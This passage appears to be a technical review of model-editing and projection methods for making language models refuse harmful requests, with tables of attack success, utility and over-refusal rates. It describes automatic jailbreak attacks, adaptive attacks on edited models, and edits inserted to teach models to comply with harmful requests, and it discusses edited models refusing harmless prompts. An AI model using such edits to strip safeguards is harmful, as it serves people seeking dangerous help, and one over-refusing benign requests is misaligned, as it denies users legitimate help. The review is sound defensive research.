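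While searching for the new value, the editor also penalizes any change in the model's answer to a "What is" question about the harmful word, such as "What is a bomb?". This should let the model keep answering such questions. DELMAN gives this penalty 0.0625 times the weight of the error on the refusal.

The edit makes all the harmful words lead to the same refusal sentence, which worked better than varied refusals in a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues report in *EVA* that one type of attack succeeded 54.5 per cent of the time before the edit, 0.8 per cent with the fixed sentence, and 21.3 per cent with a different, more detailed refusal for each request. They suggest that a small change to a few layers can't reliably encode many different replies.

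#### Results against attacks

The researchers tested the edits with three automatic attacks, which add to a harmful request or reword it until a model complies. The table gives average attack success rates over four sets of harmful requests for Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training. It also includes scores from MT-Bench, in which another language model grades a model's replies out of 10 in 80 short conversations.

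| Method | Attack success rate, per cent | MT-Bench | Time to apply, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 6.77 | – |
| LoRA | 23.2 | 5.64 | 1.5 |
| LED | 8.8 | 3.70 | 6.2 |
| Circuit Breakers | 7.3 | 5.25 | 1.0 |
| EVA | 6.8 | 6.84 | 0.4 |

LED fine-tunes several layers chosen for their role in safety, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal vectors when they become harmful. Attacks succeeded half a percentage point less often after EVA than after Circuit Breakers. With about 1,500 attack prompts, chance could produce a gap of around two points, so the two methods were about equally effective against these attacks. EVA's advantage is that it did much less damage to the model's conversation. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded 8.6 per cent of the time after LoRA, 2.6 per cent after LED and 0.1 per cent after EVA's edit.

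The comparison with LoRA was not entirely even. LoRA learned from a separate GPT-4 refusal for each request, while the edit used one fixed sentence, and the test on Llama-3.1 shows how much that choice can matter. Wang and colleagues gave LoRA varied refusals because they expected it to answer everything with the fixed sentence if trained only on that sentence. They also had to write their own version of LED because its designers had not released any code.

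The attack prompts in these comparisons were developed against the unedited models. A real attacker would adapt to the edit, so Wang and colleagues ran the attacks again directly on the edited models.

| Model | Unedited: attack success, per cent | Edited: old attacks | Edited: new attacks | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1 | 6.8 | 11.2 | 6.77 → 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.89 → 6.31 |
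| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.93 → 7.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.79 → 7.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 8.82 → 8.48 |

Most of the protection remained under the new attacks. But on Qwen2.5, they succeeded about nine times as often as the old ones, so the first result had greatly overstated the edited model's safety. The new attacks used the same settings as the old ones, so an attacker who spent more time on each prompt might succeed more often.

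The score counts only harmful answers, so broken text would count as safe, as it would in the DINM study. The MT-Bench results make a general breakdown unlikely, because a model that mostly repeated itself could not score 6 or more. But the edited model might still produce broken text after a harmful word, where the edit acts.

#### Several categories of harm

The DELMAN experiments also included sequences of four edits, each covering one category of harmful behaviour. Later edits didn't weaken the protection from earlier ones. In two of these runs on Llama-2, MT-Bench scores were 6.35 and 6.64, compared with 6.31 when all 200 requests were edited in at once. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often, up to 10 per cent of the time on one set of requests. These results look better than DINM's over ten edits, though a sequence of four edits is short.

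An edit based on one category often protected the model in others. For example, an edit based on words about chemical and biological weapons also reduced harmful answers about misinformation. To explain this, Wang and colleagues show that keys for harmful words from different categories overlap when projected onto two dimensions. They infer that the model represents malicious intent similarly across subjects. Another possible explanation is that the edit makes the model more likely to refuse in general, which would reduce harmful answers in every category.

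### Is the cost negligible?

Wang and colleagues state in *EVA* that the edit causes negligible loss on general reasoning tasks. On MT-Bench, however, scores fell by between 0.34 and 0.58 for four of the five models and rose slightly for Vicuna. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, so some of this could be chance, but drops on four of five models suggest a real but modest loss. EVA still scored higher on MT-Bench than LED or Circuit Breakers for every model. LoRA scored higher than EVA for Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3.1, but it gave much weaker protection.

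The claim about reasoning rests on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems used in several earlier experiments. According to the paper, the scores measure accuracy and hardly changed in any model. But the reported scores are implausibly high, at 0.982 for Vicuna-7B and 0.977 for Llama-2-7B-Chat before any edit. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 24.1 per cent of GSM8K problems.

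Neither the DELMAN paper nor the EVA paper describes a scoring method that would explain this gap. The score can't be the share of problems that a model solves by writing out its own answer. It can also hardly detect a loss. LED nearly halved Vicuna's MT-Bench score, from 6.77 to 3.70, but lowered its "reasoning" score only from 0.982 to 0.974. An unchanged score after an EVA edit is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning was preserved.

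The other six tasks are more informative. Llama-3.1's and Qwen2.5's scores changed little on most of them, but Mistral's summarization score fell from 0.255 to 0.205 and its dialogue score from 0.664 to 0.614. The loss in performance seems to vary a good deal between models.

### From a steering direction to weight changes

Steer2Edit uses a steering vector to decide which weights to change permanently, instead of adding the vector while the model runs. Sun and colleagues collect the model's refusals of harmful requests and its helpful answers to harmless ones. In each layer, they subtract the average attention output over the helpful answers from the average over the refusals, then do the same for the feed-forward output. Each difference is a steering direction, *v*. The two groups of answers differ in subject as well as in whether the model refused, so *v* may partly represent harmful subjects.

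The method then goes through every attention head and feed-forward neuron. If *W* is the matrix of a component's output weights, the edit adds

Δ = *λ v̂ k̂*ᵀ

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1, and *k̂* is *W*ᵀ*v* scaled to length 1. For an input *h*, the component's output changes by *λv̂*(*k̂*ᵀ*h*). The number *k̂*ᵀ*h* is proportional to *v*ᵀ*Wh*, which measures how strongly the component already pushes towards refusal on that input. With a positive *λ*, the edit therefore adds most where the component was already pushing hard. If the component was pushing away from refusal, the edit pushes it further away.

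The size of *λ* depends on the component's average behaviour. Let *g* be the cosine between *v* and the component's average output, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Then

*λ* = sign(*g*) × max(|*g*| − *ρα*, 0) / (*ρ*(1 − *α*))

Here *ρ* limits the overall size of the edit, and *α* controls how many components the edit leaves unchanged. With *ρ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.8, the method leaves unchanged any component whose |*g*| is below 0.16. A component with *g* = 0.20 gets a *λ* of 1, and one with *g* = −0.20 gets −1, which reduces its effect against refusal.

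Sun and colleagues tested the edit with two kinds of attack and counted the refusals. "Utility" is the average score on GSM8K and on multiple-choice tests of common sense and programming. Qwen2.5-VL can also take images, but they tested it only on text. Dream-7B writes by gradually filling in a blank text instead of adding one token at a time.

| Model | Attacks refused, per cent | Utility | GSM8K |
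|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 | 24.1 → 18.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 | 48.3 → 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 | 86.1 → 85.0 |
| Dream-7B | 51.5 → 88.0 | 33.8 → 18.8 | 15.2 → 0.6 |

The loss of utility ranged from almost nothing on Qwen2.5-VL to nearly half on Dream-7B. Llama-2-70B, despite its larger size, lost almost a third of its utility and nearly half of its mathematics score. These losses may be partly due to how the researchers chose the settings. They ranked possible edits by the improvement in refusals, so the edits they selected were not necessarily the best compromise between refusals and utility.

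Steering was less effective than the edit for a similar loss of utility. On Llama-2-70B, the strongest steering that kept utility at about the same level (37.9) led the model to refuse 79.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 97.0 per cent after the edit. Fine-tuning on the same small set of refusals also worked less well. Training every weight often made models refuse harmless requests, and a very small LoRA correction had almost no effect.

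#### Counting refusals

The safety score counts refusals, so meaningless text doesn't improve it. One of Sun and colleagues' control experiments happens to show why this matters. They removed the part of the formula that leaves most components alone, so the edit changed nearly all of them. Llama-2-7B then refused 0.05 per cent of attacks, and its utility fell to 6.3. A test that counted only harmful answers might have rated this ruined model as very safe. The researchers also tried each candidate edit on 20 simple prompts first and discarded any edit that produced repetition or nonsense.

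Another control replaced the cosine *g*, which the method uses to compare layers, with a raw product, which is larger wherever a component's output is larger. Llama-2-7B then refused only 15.4 per cent of attacks, and its utility fell to 4.5. Internal vectors vary so much in size between layers that a few layers dominated the edit. DINM also uses raw distances when it searches for the layer where safe and unsafe replies differ most, so it may favour layers with large vectors over those that matter for refusal.

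The best edits for safety mainly changed a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers, and barely changed the feed-forward neurons. DINM and EVA changed only feed-forward matrices, and EVA changed those in early layers. These different edits can all make a model refuse more, which supports the previous section's suggestion that edits in many different places in a network can have this effect.

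### A harmful word in a harmless request

Depending on what triggers its refusals, a model edited to refuse harmful requests might also refuse a harmless question like "How do I kill a Python process?", since "kill" often appears in harmful requests. Three control experiments, in which researchers removed or replaced the part of a method that makes the edit selective, show how much this trigger matters.

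| Method and model | Usual trigger | Replacement | Effect on safety | Effect on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxEdit, Llama-3-8B | Prompts that the classifier labels as harmful | Every prompt | Safe answers to attacks: 98.6 → 99.3 per cent | Similarity on harmless requests: 95.4 → 6.7 |
| DELMAN, Llama-2-7B | The harmful word | The third-to-last word of the request | Attack success: 0.3 → 1.5 per cent | MT-Bench: 6.31 → 5.09 |
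| Steer2Edit, Llama-2-7B | Inputs on which a component already pushes towards refusal | Inputs that resemble the component's average input | Attacks refused: 88.2 → 87.9 per cent | Utility: 28.0 → 21.8 |

Safety hardly changed in any of them, while other abilities got much worse. An edit can evidently block nearly all attacks without responding specifically to harmful content, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The DELMAN result also makes it more likely that the protection across categories came partly from a general tendency to refuse.

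Alarming words play no special role in DINM. The edit changes a whole matrix, and the similarity scores for the two Llama models suggest that they could no longer give their usual answers to most requests, with or without an alarming word. ToxEdit relies on a classifier, which classifies the whole prompt from one internal vector. If its 2,000 harmless training prompts contained few alarming words, the classifier could easily learn to treat such words as a sign of harm. The similarity test might not reveal this, because ordinary requests rarely contain them.

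EVA and DELMAN are most directly exposed to the problem. They average a word's key over several sentences in order to make it independent of context, so a harmless use of the word will often have a similar key. By the least-squares formula, if the edited key is *k* and the harmless one is *k′*, a single edit changes the output for the harmless use by this fraction of the change for the edited one:

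*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k′* / *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*

In the earlier worked example, *C* had 9 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key was (1, 1). A harmless use with the key (1, 0.8) would get 82 per cent of the change, and even one with the key (1, 0.4) would get 46 per cent.

Such a change may not lead to a refusal, because later layers combine the word's new value with the rest of the prompt. The penalty on "What is …?" questions selects values that still allow a normal answer to those questions. But "How do I kill a Python process?" is phrased as a request for instructions, so its form is closer to the harmful examples than to the harmless ones. Neither paper tests its edited text models on a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as XSTest, so the papers don't show how often the models would refuse such requests.

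Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of words matters. When Wang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of GPT-4o to pick out the harmful words, the two models agreed on only 54.5 per cent of them. The edited model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.31 to 5.39, while attacks still succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time. Choosing words that also occur in ordinary requests therefore seems to harm the model's conversational ability more than its safety.

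Steer2Edit doesn't use a list of words, so a harmless request with an alarming word triggers the edit only to the extent that the model's components already react to it as something to refuse. The edit should therefore make existing mistakes worse rather than create a new kind. Sun and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 60.1 per cent of them and the edited model refused 66.4 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Steering that produced about the same over-refusal (65.8 per cent) made the model refuse only 60.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 88 per cent after the edit.

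The edit improved Llama-2's defense against attacks by 38 points but raised its refusal rate on these harmless prompts by six points. Llama-2 was already refusing most of the harmless prompts, so the increase means it stopped answering about one in six of those it had previously answered.

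## Protecting other abilities while safety is changed

The least-squares edits described earlier penalize damage to the model's handling of ordinary text but still allow some. With null-space projection, the editor chooses inputs to protect, then removes every part of a weight change that would alter the layer's output on them. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this technique to fact editing and suggested that it could also improve a model's safety, mathematics or biochemistry without weakening its other abilities. Other researchers have since tried it for safety, and their results depended heavily on which inputs they protected.

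### How the projection works

The editor starts with text on which the layer should keep working as before. Running the model on this text gives a key for each token, and the editor places these keys side by side as the columns of a matrix, *K*₀. The layer's outputs for them are *WK*₀. After a weight change Δ, the outputs become *WK*₀ + Δ*K*₀, so they stay the same only if

Δ*K*₀ = 0

A change that meets this condition does not alter the protected outputs, however large the change is. Because the layer is linear, the output for any weighted sum of protected keys also stays the same. The edit can therefore use only directions at right angles to every protected key. These directions form the null space.

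AlphaEdit finds these directions in four steps:

1. It collects keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. In Llama-3-8B, *K*₀ then has 14,336 rows and 100,000 columns.
2. It multiplies *K*₀ by its own transpose. The result has the same null space but only 14,336 columns, so it is much easier to work with.
3. It splits this matrix into perpendicular directions. Each has a number, its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the protected keys use that direction.
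4. It keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are no higher than 0.01 and places them side by side in a matrix *U*. The projection matrix is *P* = *UU*ᵀ.

Multiplying any weight change by *P* removes the parts that would act on the protected keys. AlphaEdit then looks for the projected change that best produces the new answers, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits. The solution is

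Δ = *RK*ᵀ*P*(*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *KK*ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

Here *K* and *R* are the new keys and the wanted changes in output, as in MEMIT's formula. *K*ₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and *I* is the identity matrix, which comes from the penalty on large changes. The projection *P* replaces MEMIT's covariance *C*. It doesn't depend on the new facts, so the editor calculates it once per layer and reuses it.

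### A worked example

Suppose again that keys have only two entries, and that the protected text produces only the key (1, 0). An edit that adds *r* × (*a*, *b*) to the weight matrix moves the output for any key (*x*, *y*) by *r* × (*ax* + *by*). To keep the output for (1, 0) unchanged, *a* must be zero. The table shows the edit needed to move the output for each of three different keys by exactly *r*.

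| Key to edit | Exact edit | Effect on the protected key (1, 0) | Effect on the unprotected key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | *r* × (0, 1) | None | Moves by *r* |
| (1, 0.1) | *r* × (0, 10) | None | Moves by 10*r* |
| (1, 0) | Impossible | None | None |

The edit for (1, 1) works perfectly. The key (1, 0.1) is close to the protected key, and because its second entry is so small, the edit needs a weight change ten times as large. That change applies in full to any unprotected input that uses the second direction. No edit exists for the protected key (1, 0) itself.

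AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes would make the second edit less harmful, but only because the edit would fail. In this example, AlphaEdit's formula moves the output for (1, 1) halfway to its target and the output for (1, 0.1) about 1 per cent of the way.

This problem arises in refusal edits when a word such as "kill" has nearly the same key in harmful and harmless requests. If an editor protects "How do I kill a Python process?", an edit that targets a request about killing a person can use only the small difference between the two keys. The edit will be either weak or so large that it disturbs other text. Leaving the Python question out of the protected set makes the edit easier, but the edit may then change the model's answer to it.

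Projection can't separate two requests whose keys are the same, so it may be better to edit at a token or layer where the model represents them more differently. The last token of the prompt is one candidate, since by then the model has processed the whole request.

### Harmless edits can weaken refusals

Because AlphaEdit's protected keys come from Wikipedia, an edit that meets its condition may still disturb how a layer handles harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested this in *SAME* by inserting harmless false facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then asking it harmful questions. Before any edits, the model gave unsafe answers to 12.3 per cent of these questions.

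| Harmless edits | NSE: attack success, per cent | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| 1,500 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 12.6 |
| 2,500 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 |

The percentages in the paper are consistent with a test of 700 questions, on which chance could produce gaps of about four points. AlphaEdit's rise to 21.0 per cent is much larger than that. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later fall to 17.9 per cent reflects a decline in the model's general abilities, but it could also be chance. The increases for MEMIT and NSE, another locate-then-edit method, are too small to support a conclusion.

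AlphaEdit, the only one of the three older methods that uses a projection, weakened safety the most. This fits the worked example, where protecting one direction pushes the whole edit into the others. However, MEMIT did unusually well in this experiment. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, the model favoured the right answer for 76.7 per cent of related facts that should not have changed, compared with 51.6 per cent after the same number of edits in Fang and colleagues' test. The ranking of AlphaEdit and MEMIT may therefore depend on how the researchers set them up.

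The results on Qwen3-4B-Instruct were similar. The model gave unsafe answers to 9.7 per cent of questions before editing and 15.6 per cent after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. After 3,500 edits it broke down, and Wang and colleagues could not report a figure.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) extended the editing to 10,000 harmless edits and tested refusals with XSTest. Llama-3-8B's score held up until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The score combines unsafe answers and mistaken refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model refused too little or too much. The model's MMLU score also fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, so the drop in the XSTest score was probably part of wider damage.

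### Protecting refusals as well as facts

SAME changes AlphaEdit in two ways. First, it protects the model's responses to harmful questions as well as to ordinary text. Wang and colleagues collected keys from 20,000 Wikipedia samples and from harmful questions that the unedited model already answered safely. They built one projector from both sets, which allows only changes that barely affect either, so a fact edit should leave the layer's response to those harmful questions almost unchanged.

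The second change pushes each edit in a "safety direction". To find it, the researchers gave the model the same harmful question after two different instructions, one demanding a response and one telling it to refuse anything harmful. They kept only questions on which both instructions worked. They then fitted a linear function, *T*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*, to turn the internal vector from the compliant case into the vector from the refusal. For any vector *h*, the safety direction is

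*d* = (*T*(*h*) − *h*) / |*T*(*h*) − *h*|

When SAME searches for the value that produces a new fact, it also rewards movement along *d*. In the last edited layer, it adds a small multiple of *d* to the target change in output, so *R* in AlphaEdit's formula becomes *R* + (*β*/2)*d*, where *β* sets how strongly SAME pushes the output along *d*.

Wang and colleagues report that *T* fits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.999 on pairs they had not used to fit it. This is less impressive than it sounds because both vectors in a pair come from the same question and may be nearly identical to begin with. A function that left the first vector unchanged might score almost as well, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

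#### Results when some edits are harmful

An editor may include harmful material by accident or on purpose. To simulate this, the researchers replaced some of 1,000 harmless edits with edits that taught the model to agree to harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates as percentages.

| Share of harmful edits | Llama-3-8B: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME | Qwen3-4B: MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SAME |
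|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 39.1 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 45.3 | 8.3 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 31.7 | 21.6 | 53.6 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 55.4 | 61.1 | 43.7 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 16.7 |

SAME protected Qwen well but Llama only partly. When half of the edits were harmful, Llama's attack success rate still rose to three and a half times its original level. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the rate with the same share of harmful edits was 17.4 per cent in the paper's table and 19.0 in its text, compared with 39.9 for AlphaEdit. SAME inserted the new facts about as reliably as the other methods, and its MMLU scores matched or exceeded AlphaEdit's in most cases.

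Wang and colleagues argue that SAME could also resist deliberate attacks. After 100 harmful edits and no harmless ones, the attack success rate was 10.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B, but Llama's rate had more than doubled, from 12.3 to 25.7 per cent. They nevertheless describe the results as very close to those of the unedited models. An attacker who has access to the model's weights also has no reason to choose SAME over a method without safeguards.

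In a separate test, another language model tried to draw harmful answers out of the edited models in conversations of up to ten rounds. When half of the edits were harmful, it succeeded in 1 of 82 conversations after SAME, 23 after MEMIT and 43 after AlphaEdit. The researchers did not report a result for an unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the resistance seen after SAME the model already had before editing.

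#### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues also ran SAME without the safety direction, leaving only the joint projector. With 20 per cent of the edits harmful, Qwen's attack success rate was 13.3 per cent, compared with 53.6 for AlphaEdit and 10.6 for the full method. The projector seems to account for most of the benefit on Qwen. On Llama, the rate was 42.0 per cent with the projector alone, 54.1 for AlphaEdit and 31.7 for the full method, so the direction lowered it about as much as the projector did. Adding the direction on Llama also reduced the share of edits that carried over to rewordings, from 94.2 to 89.8 per cent.

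SAME is meant to preserve a model's existing safety while someone edits its facts. It does not teach the model to refuse requests that it previously answered. The joint projector protects the model's responses only to harmful questions that it already handled safely. After harmless edits, Llama's attack success rate stayed within half a percentage point of its original 12.3 per cent.

On Qwen, the rate did drop, from 9.7 to 5.8 per cent after 3,500 harmless edits. This could be a real gain, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

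### Projection during safety training

Researchers can add new safety by applying the projection to training instead of a single edit. Reinforcement learning scores many of a model's replies and adjusts its weights to make the better ones more likely. Reinforcement learning for safety often weakens other abilities, a loss known as the safety tax. A later section covers this loss in models that reason before they answer.

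*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed NSPO. It builds on GRPO, which samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, scores the replies. Before each training step, NSPO multiplies the proposed change to a weight matrix by a projection matrix. The researchers built the projection matrices as AlphaEdit does, but from 1,000 samples of general instructions, mathematics and code, and with a stricter eigenvalue threshold of 0.0005.

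If every step satisfies Δ*K*₀ = 0, so does their sum. The protection therefore lasts throughout training, provided each step follows the projected gradient exactly. But common training algorithms such as Adam rescale the step separately for each weight, which can move it out of the null space.

The table gives results before and after NSPO training. The first three rows are attack success rates in per cent, where lower is better, and the other rows measure ability, where higher is better.

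| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 7.5 → 0.2 | 13.8 → 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench (44 categories of risk) | 34.2 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 19.5 |
| ALERT (prompts designed to provoke harm) | 3.8 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 0.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 → 63.6 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 → 93.2 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 → 76.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
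| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 5.7 → 5.0 | 37.8 → 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 → 13.4 | 24.1 → 24.1 |

Attack success also fell on the four other safety tests, although both models were already fairly safe on those. Apart from Llama's small loss on AlpacaEval, the training had almost no measurable effect on the models' abilities. Other methods balanced safety and ability less well on Qwen. W-DOOR made the model about as safe on HarmBench as NSPO did but cut its GSM8K score to 57.9 per cent. BFPO raised the model's GSM8K score to 83.9 per cent but left HarmBench attacks succeeding 11.3 per cent of the time.

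Some of the ability tests resemble the protected text. The protected mathematics samples came from GSM8K, and the protected general instructions came from the project on which AlpacaEval is based. The steady scores on MMLU and OlympiadBench are better evidence that the protection extends beyond the protected text. None of the seven ability tests focuses on harmless requests that sound harmful, where extra refusals would be most likely.

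#### Choosing how much to protect

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with GRPO, the same training without the projection. GRPO alone made the models safe but reduced their general abilities. Adding its usual penalty for moving away from the original model preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. NSPO did well on both safety and general abilities, which suggests that the projection produced the better balance.

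The trade-off remained, however. When the researchers increased the number of protected samples from 500 to 2,000, general abilities improved but safety got worse. Lowering the eigenvalue threshold, which leaves fewer directions open to change, had the same effect. These results match the worked example, in which each new protected direction leaves less room for safety training.

Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step can't make the training objective worse, but their proof doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the only useful change would act on a protected key, as with (1, 0) in the example, the projection reduces the step to zero.

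*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related method, OGPSA, which protects performance on a few reference tasks instead of a layer's outputs. For each task, it calculates the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the model's error on that task changes fastest. It then removes from each safety step any part that lies along these gradients:

*g*′ = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

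Here *g* is the safety gradient, and *U* contains perpendicular directions that span the reference gradients. The remaining step leaves the reference errors unchanged only to first order, which means the protection is less accurate for larger steps. The gradients also change as the model does, so OGPSA has to recalculate them regularly.

### Projection while the model runs

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar projection for steering. A small network predicts the score that a model of human preferences will give a reply. For each new token, DNAlign searches for a "control signal", a vector that would raise this predicted score when added to the language model's internal state. Before adding the signal, DNAlign removes from it the directions that the language model's final-layer vectors use most on 20,000 neutral prompts.

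The table shows results for two models. HH-RLHF contains both harmful and harmless prompts, while SHP contains mostly everyday questions. Reward is the preference model's score, and quality is another language model's score out of 10.

| Model and prompts | Reward, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.14 → 1.23 | 5.36 → 6.16 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 0.39 → 1.08 | 6.33 → 6.97 |
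| Qwen-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.55 → 0.94 | 7.15 → 7.38 |
| Qwen-7B, SHP | 0.39 → 0.99 | 6.66 → 6.90 |

These scores don't measure how many harmful requests the models refused. The preference model rewards helpfulness as well as safety. It also provided the rewards for training the small network, so DNAlign optimizes for the same score that the researchers used to judge it. DNAlign slightly lowered the model's quality on some other sets of harmless prompts. It is also slow when a model handles few prompts at a time. With DNAlign, Qwen-7B took 124 minutes to answer 1,000 prompts at the smallest batch size, compared with 51 minutes without it. At the largest batch size, the difference was about two minutes.

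DNAlign's projection also gives a weaker guarantee than AlphaEdit's. AlphaEdit's projected weight change has no effect on a protected input, because multiplying the two gives zero. DNAlign adds a control signal to the model's state whatever the prompt, so the state changes even when the signal is at right angles to it. For example, adding the signal (0, 1) to the state (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which can lead to a different next word. In Dang and colleagues' results on SHP, the reward for answers to harmless prompts more than doubled, which confirms that the signals change those answers.

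### Where the guarantee ends

Fang and colleagues prove that a projected edit leaves the layer's outputs on protected keys unchanged. If this held exactly for every token of a text, the edited layer would pass the same vectors to later layers as before, so the model would process that text exactly as it did originally.

In practice the condition holds only approximately. With 100,000 protected keys and 14,336 directions, the keys will usually have at least a small component in every direction, so the true null space may be empty. AlphaEdit therefore also allows edits in directions where the protected keys have very small components. If a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01 and an edit changes the output by *r* per unit of the key in that direction, the total squared disturbance over the protected keys is 0.01|*r*|². An edit ten times as large causes a hundred times the squared disturbance,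 or |*r*|². Edits for keys that resemble protected ones are the most likely to need such large changes.

Later layers can amplify these small disturbances. They also receive slightly different keys, while AlphaEdit still uses a projector calculated from the original model. Both kinds of error can add up over thousands of edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's edits worked on all four models they tested at 2,000 edits, but did no better than chance at 5,000. They suggest that the null space may have filled up. But GPT-J's success rate then returned to 97.8 per cent at 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if the null space was full, so part of the drop may come from the test itself.

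The method doesn't suit every model either. On Gemma-2-2B, only 45.3 per cent of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded, and the share of related facts that stayed correct fell from 86.1 to 55.2 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra step in this model that rescales the feed-forward layer's output. Rescaling could make edits fail by changing the size of the inserted value. But it can't break the protection by itself, because any output the edit leaves unchanged is still unchanged after rescaling. The damage to related facts more likely came from keys outside the protected set.

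The protected set limits the guarantee more than anything else does. Including a question in the set doesn't fully protect its answer, because each token the model writes produces a new key. Unless the set also includes the answer's tokens, an edit can leave the model's processing of the question unchanged and still change the reply partway through.

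## Editing to improve mathematics and specialist skills

Edits for mathematics and specialist skills are meant to strengthen something a model already does fairly well. They have raised mathematics scores, sometimes by a lot, with little measurable loss in other abilities. But most of the gains came from stopping particular failures, such as a wrong step in a familiar kind of problem, an arithmetic error or endless repetition. There is much less evidence that edits can add skill in medicine, science or code.

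### Finding where a solution goes wrong

Constructive Circuit Amplification, Prakash and colleagues' method, is meant for models that can often solve a problem but sometimes make a mistake while reasoning. The schoolchildren problem mentioned earlier is about 67 fourth graders, 38 of them girls, some of whom are absent. Gemma-2-9B solved it when it always picked its most likely token, but sometimes failed when it picked tokens partly at random. In one failed attempt, it correctly worked out that there were 29 boys and noted that six girls were absent. It then wrote "but no" where it should have written "but the", and reached a wrong answer.

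The simplest way to find the error is to take the first token that differs between the two solutions, but this can pick the wrong token. Here the first difference was the punctuation after "girls", a comma in one solution and a full stop in the other. When the researchers gave the model the text up to and including the full stop, it still reached the right answer, so the full stop had not caused the error.

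The better way is to test each token in turn. If the wrong solution consists of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃ and so on, the researchers give the model the first *k* of them, let it finish with its most likely tokens, and check the answer. The pivotal token is the *yₖ* for which

- the model reaches the right answer after *y*₁ … *yₖ*₋₁
- it reaches a wrong answer after *y*₁ … *yₖ*.

In the example, this token is "no". If the model's usual solution is wrong, the researchers instead sample a correct one and look for the token that leads the model toward a correct answer.

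Next, the researchers train the switches described earlier, one for each attention head and neuron, to find the components that favour the right token. A switch set to *m*, between 0 and 1, changes a component's output from *h* to (1 + *m*)*h*, and the training minimizes

−(score of the right token − score of the wrong token) + *λ* × (sum of all switches)

A larger *λ* leaves fewer switches on. The researchers then train only the selected components, using the same pairs of right and wrong tokens, and keep the version of the model that does best on a separate set of problems.

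### Does it matter which components change?

Prakash and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. They also ran the last step with every component allowed to change, to see whether choosing components helped. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test problems, with gains in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Share of components chosen | Gain, chosen components | Gain, any component | Gain, LoRA |
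|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 0.17% | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 1.59% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 0.44% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 0.25% | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The paper's summary gives 1.59 per cent as the smallest share of components changed, but it is the largest in the results. All four gains from the method are too large to be due to chance. However, restricting the change to the chosen components made a difference of at most 1.2 points, and the unrestricted version did better on two models.

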